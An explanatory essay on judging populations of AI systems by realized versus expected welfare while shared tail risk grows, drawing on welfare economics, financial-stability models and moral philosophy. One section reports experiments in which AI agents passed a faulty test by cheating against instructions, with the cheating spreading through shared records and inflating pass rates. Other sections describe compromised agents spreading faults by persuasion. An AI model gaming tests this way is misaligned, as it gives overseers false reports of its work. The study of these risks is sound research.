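# Judging AI populations by realized or expected welfare when they build up tail risk

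## What is being judged, and what ex ante and ex post mean

Many AI systems now work at the same time for many people. Together they can make those people slightly better off each year while the chance of one large failure that hits everyone at once slowly rises. Whether such a population of systems is doing well is a question for welfare economics, the study of when one social arrangement is better than another, which moral philosophers have also debated. The population can be judged by the welfare people have actually had, the welfare each person can expect once the risk is counted, or how welfare would be distributed among them in each possible outcome.

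A mild case came on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. A day later, nobody had publicly confirmed a common cause. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once. Some users lost a few hours of access. Suppose instead that the failure had destroyed savings or cut off medical care, after years of service that benefited everyone. It is not obvious how much weight to give the benefits of those years and how much to give the danger that built up during them.

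An *AI population* here means many AI systems acting at once for many people, with no single goal that they all share. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses two examples to explain what counts as sharing a goal. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together have different jobs, but they exist only for the joint product, so they amount to one unit. Trading agents that each seek a profit do not, even if they all have the same kind of goal, because each can pursue its own profit at the expense of the others or of the market. The paper's "societies" are narrower than AI populations because their members must also interact over time under common rules. That excludes commercial chatbots, which serve billions of people without influencing one another. An AI population includes them because systems that never interact can still fail together.

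A *shared failure* hits the whole AI population, and everyone who depends on it, at once. It requires a common weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats a foundation model used by many agents as an exposure that adding more agents does not dilute. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a simulated market in which more capable models behaved more alike, which became a liability once they had the same misinformation.

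Total welfare here includes the welfare of the people who rely on the AI population, but not any welfare the AI systems may have.

### States, prospects and expected welfare

Judging anything under risk requires a list of what could happen. Each item on the list is a *state*, one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) gives the example of Mount Vesuvius. "Vesuvius erupts this century" is too loose to be a state, because it doesn't specify when the eruption comes or how much lava flows, and people's fates depend on both. Similarly, "the AI population fails" is not a state if it doesn't specify who suffers.

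A *prospect* is a table with a row for each person and a column for each state. Each cell gives that person's welfare in that state, and each column has a probability. Deciding whether to run an AI population for another year means choosing between two of these tables, one with the population and one without it.

The numbers in the cells are useful only if welfare is measurable and comparable between people, so that 10 units are the same amount whoever has them. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, assumes this. He also assumes that a person's *expected welfare* correctly measures that person's interests before the outcome is known. Expected welfare is the welfare in each state multiplied by the state's probability, added up along the row. Averaging welfare is less reckless than averaging money would be. Most people would take a sure $50,000 over a coin toss between $100,000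 and nothing, because the first $50,000 would do more for their lives than the next, and welfare numbers already include that difference.

We assume for now that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that economists reserve the word "risk" for this situation, with roulette as the standard example. They use "uncertainty" when the problem comes with no probabilities and each person has to supply their own, as in betting on a horse race. Large AI failures look much more like the horse race, but the definitions are easier to learn with roulette.

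A *tail risk* is a small probability of a very large loss. Expected welfare weights that loss only by its probability, so a 0.6 percent chance of losing 150 lowers a person's expected welfare by 0.9, the same as a certain loss of 0.9.

In its simplest form, the Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it. Hardly any welfare economists dispute that, but when there is risk, we have to choose what the principle applies to. The *ex ante Pareto principle* applies it to prospects, so an option is better if every person's prospects are better under it. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses a test of this kind for an algorithm that many people use simultaneously. The algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type of person can expect to do better with it than by tackling the task alone.

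The other principle, *dominance*, compares outcomes one state at a time. If one option gives the better outcome in every state, it is the better option. People who accept dominance reason that they don't need to know which state will occur, because the same option is better in all of them.

### Realized welfare and the two approaches

*Realized welfare* is the welfare people have in the state that actually occurs, so it can only be known afterwards. If an AI population has run for three years without failing, its realized record includes three years of gains and none of the losses that might have happened.

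The ex ante and ex post approaches both belong to the moment of choice, before anyone knows which state will occur. Both take in every state and every probability. What separates them is the order of two operations. The *ex ante approach* goes along the rows first: work out each person's expected welfare, then combine the results across persons. The *ex post approach* goes down the columns first: combine across persons within each state, then average over the states. In symbols, let *W* be the rule that turns several people's welfare into a single number, let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be their welfare, and let *E* stand for averaging over states. Then:

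- ex ante value = *W*(*E*[*u*₁], *E*[*u*₂], …)
- ex post value = *E*[*W*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …)]

The ex post approach judges a decision by the outcomes that were possible when people made it and their probabilities, even though "ex post" means "after the fact". Adler and Sanchirico warn against reading the term as judgment by what actually happened, and they offer plainer names, "expected individual well-being" for ex ante and "expected social welfare" for ex post. Even if an AI population has caused no harm, the ex post approach still counts the catastrophe that could have occurred, weighted by its probability at the time of the decision.

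The order of the operations can change the answer. Adler and Sanchirico imagine a society of two people, Janet and John, with a choice between two policies. One is a gamble that adds 900 to the welfare of either Janet or John, with equal probability, and nothing to the other's. The second policy adds 400 to each for certain. Suppose both people start from zero and *W* is the sum of the square roots of their welfare. This sum gives more weight to gains for the worse off. Raising someone from 0 to 100 adds 10 to *W*, while raising someone from 800 to 900 adds less than 2.

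| | State A (probability ½) | State B (probability ½) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble:** Janet | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| **Gamble:** John | 0 | 900 | 450 |
| Sum of square roots | 30 | 30 | 42.4 |
| **Sure policy:** Janet | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| **Sure policy:** John | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Sum of square roots | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The ex post approach averages the sums in the two state columns, which gives 30 for the gamble and 40 for the sure policy, so the sure policy ranks higher. The ex ante approach uses the right-hand column, where the gamble ranks higher, by 42.4 to 40. The facts, the probabilities and the rule for combining people are the same in both calculations.

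Whichever state occurs, the gamble leaves one person 900 ahead of the other. The ex post calculation reflects this gap, while the ex ante calculation reflects only that Janet and John have equal chances. Those equal chances have value in themselves if the economist Peter Diamond's coin-toss argument about fairness is correct. Adler and Sanchirico describe the choice as between "the equality of prospects" and "the prospects for equality".

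The two principles also conflict in this table. Janet and John each expect 450 from the gamble and 400 from the sure policy, so the gamble is better by the ex ante Pareto principle. But the sure policy scores 40 and the gamble 30 in both state A and state B, so the sure policy is better by dominance. Anyone who ranks outcomes by this sum of square roots has to give up one of the principles.

The conflict doesn't depend on somebody ending up with nothing, as always happens in the gamble. Mongin and Pivato give a pair of prospects in which the two people receive either 9 and 81 or 25 and 64, with even odds on who gets the larger amount. Each person's expected welfare is slightly higher in the first prospect (45 against 44.5), but the sum of the square roots is higher in the second (13 against 12), whoever gets the larger amount.

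The disagreement disappears if *W* is a plain sum. The gamble is then worth 900 in each state, and 450 plus 450 is also 900, because a total is the same whether we add the rows or the columns first. Adler and Sanchirico show that, among rules that treat people alike and count a gain as an improvement when nobody loses, only the plain sum guarantees that the two approaches agree. This also follows from a stronger theorem by John Harsanyi. So the choice between ex ante and ex post matters only to someone who cares about how welfare is distributed as well as how much there is.

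### A population that gains every year and can fail

In an invented case for comparing the positions, 1,000 people each have welfare 200. An AI population raises each person's welfare by 1 a year. It can also fail, and in the first version of the case a failure hits all 1,000 people at once and lowers each person's welfare by 150. The probability of a failure in year *t* is 0.2*t* percent, so it rises from 0.2 percent in year 1 to 2 percent in year 10. This rise represents growing dependence on systems with the same weaknesses.

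In year *t* a person's expected loss is 150 × 0.002*t*, or 0.3*t*. The gain is 1, so the expected balance for the year is 1 − 0.3*t*.

| Year | Probability of failure that year | Expected balance for the year, per person | Expected total since the start, per person | Chance of no failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | +0.7 | +0.7 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.6% | +0.1 | +1.2 | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | −0.2 | +1.0 | 98.0% |
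| 6 | 1.2% | −0.8 | −0.3 | 95.9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | −2.0 | −6.5 | 89.5% |

The expected balance for the year turns negative in year 4. The change will almost certainly not be visible, because people still have a 99.2 percent chance of gaining 1 that year, compared with 99.4 percent the year before. By year 6 the expected total since the start is also negative, yet more than 95 percent of such populations would have had no losses.

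After ten years, about 90 percent of them would show an unbroken run of gains worth 10 per person. The expected ten-year total is still minus 6.5, because a single failure turns a total of plus 10 into minus 140. This figure assumes that failures can recur and that the yearly gains continue after a failure. If the first failure ended the AI population, the expected total would be about minus 6, so these assumptions have little effect on the result.

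The second version is the same except that each person faces the 0.2*t* percent probability independently, as if each of the 1,000 relied on a separate system with its own faults. Over ten years, about 110 losses of 150 units each should occur. The expected total per person is again minus 6.5, but it is now practically impossible for the whole group to avoid a loss. With so many independent draws, the average realized total per person will probably be within a few units of minus 6.5.

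Year 3, judged alone and starting from welfare 200, will be the test case for comparing the positions. It is the last year with a positive expected balance, and that balance is small. Using a single year also avoids negative welfare, which has no real square root and would result if a person suffered two losses of 150.

Without the AI population, everyone stays at 200 in year 3. With it, each person has a 99.4 percent chance of ending the year at 201 and a 0.6 percent chance of ending it at 51, so each person's expected welfare is 200.1. These figures are the same in both versions, as is the group's expected gain of 100 units (1,000 units of benefit less 900 units of expected loss).

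The outcomes look quite different, however. If failure is shared, there are only two possible states. Either all 1,000 people have a welfare of 201, or all of them have 51. If losses are scattered, there is a separate state for every possible set of victims. A typical one has about 6 people at 51 and about 994 at 201. The chance that nobody loses is roughly 1 in 400, and the chance that everybody does is practically zero.

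## How AI populations can deliver steady gains while a shared risk grows

The running example assumes a constant gain and a probability of failure that rises by 0.2 points a year. Real AI populations could follow this pattern in at least four ways. Many systems may depend on the same base model, a fault may spread from one system to the next, people may lose the ability to manage without AI, or the systems may use up a resource they all need.

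The evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured how cheating spreads among real AI agents on laboratory tasks and recorded language models exhausting a simulated energy reserve. The argument about shared base models rests on mathematics and on simulations with invented parameters. The argument about the loss of fallbacks is mostly conjecture.

### Many agents on one base model

A base model is a large trained model on which companies build many products. Nagaraj and Lee, both Federal Reserve economists, compare the agents that run on it to a bank's borrowers. If borrowers default for unrelated reasons, a bank with thousands of them can predict its yearly losses closely, because individual bad luck averages out. But a recession hits many borrowers together, so banks also hold capital, a reserve against unusually large losses. For agents on one base model, a bad update or an attack that works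 on all of them acts like a recession.

The central result of their second chapter splits the harm from each agent into two parts:

harm from agent *k* = *J* + *ξ*ₖ

*J* is the common shock, which is the same for every agent. It equals *M* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. *ξ*ₖ is the harm from agent *k*'s own faults. It has mean *μ* and is independent across agents. As the number of agents grows, the average of the *ξ*ₖ approaches *μ*, but averaging leaves *J* unchanged.

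To measure the tail, Nagaraj and Lee use *expected shortfall*, the average loss in some worst share of cases. In one example, *M* is 1, *p* is 3 percent and *μ* is 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.18. A large population then loses 1.15 per agent if the shock comes and 0.15 if it doesn't. The worst 5 percent of cases consists of 3 percentage points with the shock and 2 without it, so the average loss in those cases is 0.75. Adding agents does not lower that figure, and a simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. In general, if the worst share of cases is *w* and *p* is no larger than *w*, adding agents cannot bring expected shortfall below *Mp*/*w* + *μ*. Without a common shock, expected shortfall falls towards the expected loss as the population grows.

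The same averaging helps explain the steady gains. In a larger population, individual faults cancel out more completely, so results vary less from year to year. The common shock still harms each agent as much as it would in a small one, so a large population can have a very smooth record whether or not its members share a serious weakness.

The two versions of the running example also differ in this way. In the worst 1 percent of cases in year 3, the group's average welfare is about 199 if losses are scattered (13 or 14 victims instead of the usual 6) and 111 if failure is shared.

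The tail can grow even if the expected loss stays the same. Suppose every agent faces a 3 percent chance of a shock, as above, but the shocks coincide only for agents on the most popular model. The expected loss is always 0.18, but the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases rises from close to 0.18 if no two agents share a model to about 0.47 if half of them use the popular model and 0.75 if they all do. So if the popular model is slightly better, every agent that switches to it improves its own results and increases the shared tail risk.

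A simulation in Nagaraj and Lee's first chapter puts the effect in dollars. It covers only financial losses that somebody can make good afterwards, and the expected loss is $59 per agent. The capital needed against the 99 percent tail, that is, against the worst 1 percent of cases, is much larger:

| Population | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
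| 256 agents on one base model | $782 |

Pooling 256 agents cuts the capital per agent by 93 percent if they are independent and by 65 percent if they share a model. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to illustrate the structure and did not estimate them from data, so the fivefold gap between the last two rows is not a finding about any real system.

A second calculation in the same chapter, also based on invented parameters, includes all financial losses and models an attack on a single agent. An attack simultaneously makes harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in reach. If these three factors were independent, multiplying their averages would give an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated figure is $1,775. Attacks hit 3 percent of sessions but account for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. Someone who estimated each factor separately from ordinary sessions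 would therefore miss most of the danger.

A reserve is little help against harm that nobody can undo, such as leaked medical records. For such harm, Nagaraj and Lee prove that neither a larger population nor better detection after the fact lowers the floor. Removing the agents' ability to perform the harmful action does lower it, as does exposing fewer agents to the common fault. The proof assumes that review always comes too late to stop the action. For the single-agent version of the result, they concede that review can partly replace prevention if it sometimes blocks the action in time. The result is therefore strongest for agents that act without waiting for approval.

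None of this by itself makes a shared failure more probable over time. A common model changes how many agents fail together, but the chance that any one of them fails can stay the same. Nagaraj and Lee's later chapters suggest that attackers might make the danger rise with adoption. If a single exploit works on every agent, attackers gain more from it as the number of agents grows, while the effort needed to find it does not increase. The floor then rises with the population. How fast it would rise in practice is unknown, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such quantities from real deployments the central open problem.

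### Calmer markets and more complete runs

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) links adoption to the probability of collapse more explicitly, using a model of a market of human and AI investors after a shock. Each investor either stays or runs, for example by selling assets or withdrawing funds. A crisis follows if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience *θ*, a number between 0 and 1. Staying costs *c*, and pays *b* if there is no crisis. Running neither costs nor pays anything.

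Each investor has a slightly noisy estimate of *θ* and chooses based on what they expect the others to do. An investor at the tipping point treats every share of others running, from none to all, as equally likely, so the chance that the share who run is below *θ* is *θ*. Staying is worthwhile if *θ* times *b* is more than *c*. The tipping point is therefore *θ** = *c*/*b*, and the system collapses when *θ* is below it.

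AI enters this model in three ways. First, it gives investors better information. More precise estimates don't move the tipping point, but they lead fewer investors to run when the system is sound and almost all of them to run when it is not.

Speed does move the tipping point. Suppose a human who tries to run succeeds only with probability *p*, because of delays, while an AI investor always succeeds. If AI investors make up a share *m* of the market, then

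*θ** = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *m*)*p* + *m*]

With illustrative values of *c*/*b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, the tipping point is 0.40 in a market of humans, 0.45 when half the investors are AI, and 0.50 when all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.43 would survive the shock in the all-human market but collapse in the half-AI market.

AI systems tend to learn from the same data and have similar designs. When investors rely heavily on common information, either calm or panic can become self-fulfilling under the same conditions. A small piece of coordinated misinformation could then start a run.

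In the July 2025 version of their paper, accepted by the *Journal of Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann forecast that AI will probably lower day-to-day volatility and increase tail risk, which is almost exactly the pattern in the running example. They do not derive this forecast from the model, which describes a single decision after a single shock and so contains no daily volatility. The result about precise information gives the forecast some support, and the rest is their judgment.

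They also expect AI to stabilize markets under some conditions. It can absorb small shocks, but the outcome of larger ones depends on how well central banks and regulators prepare. They recommend that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and keep a register of the AI that firms use. They also want emergency lending that starts automatically. If AI systems can count on a central bank to step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, strategies that pay only after a deeper fall are no longer worth pursuing. They therefore don't see growing tail risk as an inevitable result of adopting AI.

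### Faults that spread between agents

A failure can also start in one agent and spread to others later. Nagaraj and Lee model this like an epidemic, where the key number is the *branching ratio*, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. Outbreaks die out after a few agents if the ratio is below 1, but above that a single fault can reach a large fraction of the population, about 80 percent when the ratio is 2. Splitting that population into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak with one starting point to 20 percent of all agents.

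Agents that can write to each other give a fault a second route to spread, because a compromised agent may persuade another to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee add the ratios for the two routes. In their simulation, the technical route had a ratio of 0.8, which is safe alone. Persuasion, with a ratio of 0.4, brought the total to 1.2, and outbreaks then reached 31 percent of the agents. At a total of 1.6, they reached 64 percent. An operator could keep adding useful connections between agents and notice no large outbreaks until the total passed 1. Adding the ratios assumes that a persuaded agent then spreads the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, the total must be higher before a large outbreak is possible.

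There is now direct evidence that reward hacking spreads among real models. Reward hacking means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code around the tests and to report any task they could not complete, so passing the faulty test meant cheating.

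| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the shared record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| With a cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The rows come from different experiments, all on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. For the last two, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent read the code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 percent after the same number of rounds.

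Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In the first round of one team experiment, 33 percent of the agents cheated even though the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Every successful cheat passed the faulty test, so anyone tracking only the pass rate would have seen results improve as the cheating spread. Contagion can therefore produce apparent gains and hidden risk at the same time.

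It is less clear how far this carries over to AI populations at work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. But the difference shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

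The type of model mattered too. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed population might therefore limit cheating that would spread throughout a population of identical models. Mixing models doesn't guarantee this, because Vaid also cites a 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5.

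Even complete diversity of models may not prevent a shared tail risk. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with nothing in common can still have one if they imitate one another more under stress. Suppose each agent's own faults cause harm of 0.15 on average, and it also takes on a fraction of the average harm caused by its peers. If the fraction is 10 percent in normal times, average harm settles at 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. If it jumps to 60 percent in a crisis, average harm rises to 0.15/0.4, or about 0.38, for all agents at once. With a 3 percent chance of a crisis, expected harm is about 0.17, but average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.29.

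The claim that AI agents imitate each other more under stress is a conjecture, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. The experiment they cite, by Hansen and Lee (2025), did not test models under stress, but its results for ordinary conditions are partly reassuring. Language models in a trading exercise followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, while financial professionals had done so 46 to 51 percent of the time. Instructions to maximize profit made the models somewhat more willing to follow the crowd.

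### Reliance that removes the fallbacks

The mechanisms so far concern how many systems fail and how often. The damage also depends on what people can do after a failure. A hospital whose scheduling system fails will lose some time if it still has staff who can schedule operations by hand. If those staff have left and nobody else has learned how, the same failure is much more serious.

In the running example, if lost skills raised the damage from 150 to 170, the expected loss in year 3 would rise from 0.9 to 1.02, and the small positive balance would turn slightly negative. The systems would be no less reliable, and people would still gain 1 in every year without a failure.

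Danielsson and Uthemann describe how AI's good performance could itself cause a shared risk to grow. AI earns trust on simple, repetitive tasks, and financial firms then give it more important ones. They compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. Financial crises are the hardest test, because each one differs from those in the historical data. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will be least reliable when the decisions matter most. They base this conclusion on what a system can learn from past data and did not test it on current models.

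Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the usual promise to keep people in control of important decisions will hold in a competitive market, since a firm that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't. A rule that bound all firms would remove that disadvantage, but somebody would have to enforce it and pay to maintain skills that are rarely needed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry from skills to influence. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, each step may bring a real improvement, while people gradually lose the leverage they would need to reverse course. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. In the running example, people would lose their fallback, the ability to stop using the AI population if they decide the risk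 has become too high.

How serious this risk is depends on whether laws and elections would keep protecting people whose work was no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic because those institutions have also relied on human participation. AI has never done most of the work in any society, so their argument is conjecture, but it does explain how the losses from a failure could become permanent without a sudden event beforehand.

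### Using up a common resource

In the last mechanism, the gains create the risk. A fishing fleet that takes more fish than the lake can replace has excellent catches for a while. AI agents could similarly overuse computing capacity, emergency reserves or other infrastructure they share.

Most research on this question with language models stems from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. The agents share a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish, for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100 units, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Researchers record how long the pool survives and the agents' total harvest.

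Early yields are misleading because overharvesting yields more at first. Agents that together take 50 units a round can continue for all 12 rounds and harvest 600. If they take 60, the pool shrinks from 100 to 80 and then to 40, so they get 60, 60 and a final 40, for a total of 160. After two rounds, however, they have harvested 120 units, compared with 100 for the group taking 50.

The amount agents can safely take can also change while their behaviour stays the same. In one of the fisheries in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents together need 35 units a round. The lake can supply 50 when its capacity is 100, but only 28 once its capacity has shrunk to 56, so a catch of 35 that used to be safe now drains it.

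Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report in *Draining the Energy Commons* that most groups of language-model agents in GovSim failed to preserve the resource. They designed a newer simulation to find out when depletion begins and what harm it does. Four copies of one model act as electricity users that generate some of their own power. At night they can draw on a shared reserve, which renews itself fastest when it is half full. Each agent is told to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. It is also told that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but it isn't asked to preserve the reserve. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know that the run will end after 24 rounds.

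Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this 180 times with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could renew at least that much, all three models kept it at or very near a sustainable level. When it could renew at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort. On average, the reserve first ran out between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model.

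Until then the agents had hardly any shortages. Over the first 12 rounds they asked for an average of 1.21 times the most the reserve could renew, and they mostly received it. Of the electricity they had to take from the public grid instead, 93 to 99 percent came in the second half of the run. This is the closest experimental counterpart to the running example, although the risk here is a predictable decline rather than a small chance of sudden failure.

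Depletion was avoidable despite the scarcity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four agents under the same conditions would sustain the reserve. Simulated users that cared only about themselves also sustained it if they gave enough weight to later rounds. More reasoning effort greatly reduced depletion by the Gemini model but did not help the other two models.

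The result also depends on how much power each agent has. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equal agents kept a shared pool of money close to its full size. When some agents had power over others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often.

The losses in the energy simulation were moderate. On average, the agents took 17 to 40 kilowatt-hours per run from the grid, compared with the 264 they needed beyond their own generation over 24 rounds. They could do this because the simulated grid never fails. An AI population that exhausted its reserve after the fallbacks had disappeared would be much worse off.

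The danger was visible early in the reserve, but not in the supply. In the runs with the greatest scarcity, the average reserve fell between rounds 5 and 7 below the level at which it renews fastest, at least seven rounds before it typically ran out.

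## Judging by realized welfare, and what a good record can show

For the first half of the energy simulation, the agents used their reserve faster than it could renew, yet had hardly any shortages. Anyone judging by realized welfare at that point would have called the arrangement a success. But people often judge doctors, banks and governments by results, and they have better reasons to do so than this example suggests.

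### The case for results

People live through only one of the possible outcomes. The earlier odds of a shared failure neither restore the savings of someone who lost them nor harm someone who came through safely. Realized welfare is what people actually have, whereas expected welfare is an analyst's calculation over all the possible outcomes. If an AI population exists to improve lives, it matters whether it has improved them.

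Realized welfare is also easier to establish than expected welfare. Some utilitarians recommend maximizing expected welfare because nobody can know in advance which act will turn out best. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, replies that expected welfare is even harder to know. Calculating it requires listing every alternative and all its possible outcomes, then assigning each outcome a value and a probability. A doctor in the United States could not even list all the alternatives, because there are at least 24,000 prescription drugs to choose from, before counting doses and combinations. A regulator would have the same problem listing every way an AI population might fail.

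Feldman's objection applies to the complete calculation, but a rough one may be enough. In the running example, the choice depends on only two unknowns, how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Both are hard to estimate, though, and any estimate is open to dispute, whereas a survey can show whether people are better off than last year.

Results also matter for accountability. The company that runs an AI population will often know more about the population's weaknesses than regulators or users do. If a favourable forecast excused any result, the company would be judging its own work. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, set out to show that people give results too much weight, but accept that results are legitimate evidence when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. This applies especially when the decision maker has a motive to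 hide what they knew.

Judging by realized welfare still requires some estimation. In the running example, the gain of 1 a year is relative to the 200 that people would have had without the AI population, which nobody observes. After ten years of growing dependence on the AI population, it may be quite hard to say what life would have been like without it.

### Right because it turned out well

Moral philosophers call the corresponding view *objectivism*, which holds that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences, whatever anyone could have known. The rival view, *prospectivism*, holds that the right act is the one it would be reasonable to choose given what the person deciding can know. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) illustrates the difference with a driver who approaches a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Getting home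 sooner would let the driver send an email that could save many people money. No car is coming, but the driver can't know that. An objectivist would say that speeding through is right if it has the best results, while a prospectivist would count the small risk of killing someone even though the road was empty.

In 1912, G. E. Moore defended objectivism, the theory that an act's rightness depends wholly on its actual results. Broad (1914) found this paradoxical at first sight, and noted how much use Moore makes of justified praise and blame. Separating rightness from blame removes some of the paradox. An objectivist can say that the driver at the empty junction acted rightly but still deserves blame, and that a careful driver who hits somebody acted wrongly but deserves none.

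Graham (2021) tentatively defends the view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. Mason discusses an earlier argument of Graham's, which starts from advice. A man has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all his evidence indicates that it isn't 6 yet. A friend who knows the real time tells him that he is obliged to turn it on now. What the friend says seems true, so the man's obligation apparently depends on the time and not on his evidence about it. Mason replies that the friend's remark is shorthand for "my evidence points to turning it on". A sensible listener would ask what that evidence was, and would then have it too.

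In the running example, objectivism makes the verdict depend on luck. Suppose two identical AI populations run through year 3 and only one fails. On this view, it was wrong to run the one that failed and right to run the other, although nobody could have told them apart when the year began. On this view it was also right to run a population that goes ten years without failing in every one of those years, including years 4 to 10, when the expected balance was negative.

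### Jackson's three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known case against objectivism in 1991. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. One drug will partly cure him. Of two other drugs, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, uses a version that assigns 40 to the partial cure, 50 to the complete cure, minus 100 to death and 0 to no treatment. At even odds, each of the two risky drugs has an expected value of minus 25.

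Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, even though she knows it is not the best one available and each risky drug has an even chance of being best.

The running example has the same structure if we add a third option for year 3, in which people run the AI population but also keep enough trained staff to take over if it fails. Keeping the staff lowers each person's welfare by 0.5 a year and reduces the damage of a failure from 150 to 20.

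| Option in year 3 | Change if no failure (99.4%) | Change if failure (0.6%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without backup staff | +1 | −149 | +0.10 |
| Run with backup staff | +0.5 | −19.5 | +0.38 |
| Do not run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the backup staff is the second-best option whether or not a failure occurs. If there is no failure, people would have done better to save the expense, and if there is one, they would have done better not to run the AI population at all. Someone who judged decisions only by their results would therefore fault keeping the staff every time, even though it has by far the highest expected welfare.

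Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. In 1986 Feldman held that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Smith calls the complete cure objectively right and the safe drug subjectively right, meaning that it is the best choice given Jill's uncertainty. Whether Jill deserves blame depends partly on whether her choice was subjectively right.

Graham objects that someone who has to decide needs one answer. He recognizes only the objective moral "ought", but he argues that killing John would be a far graver wrong than failing to cure him completely. A conscientious doctor therefore accepts the small wrong to avoid risking the grave one. On his account, the advice to prescribe the safe drug is advice about how to pursue one's goals rationally, and the devil could use the same kind of advice when choosing between a plague and an earthquake. Smith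 answers that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug even if she doesn't care about morality, so the advice can't depend on her goals. Graham later tied the advice to the goals she ideally ought to have, but Smith thinks this brings morality back in.

For Mason, outcomes are good or bad no matter who brings them about, but the right act is the most rational compromise between goodness and risk. She doesn't defend prospectivism by claiming that it is easier to follow. Jill might know that a more reasonable doctor could work out which risky drug was the cure, and still be unable to work it out herself. Telling her to do what is prospectively best would then help no more than telling her to do what is best.

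Smith, Graham and Mason would all have Jill prescribe the safe drug, and they would presumably all keep the backup staff. Their dispute therefore makes little difference to whether an AI population should run next year, before anyone has the results, but it affects what people may conclude afterwards. A clean year shows that running the population without backup staff was best for people that year, not that it was reasonable.

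### How results distort judgment

Most people find it hard to separate those two conclusions. In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to minus 3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and minus 0.05 when the man died. The students had all the information the physician had, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the result. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that results should not count, but those seven still rated decisions more favorably when the results were good.

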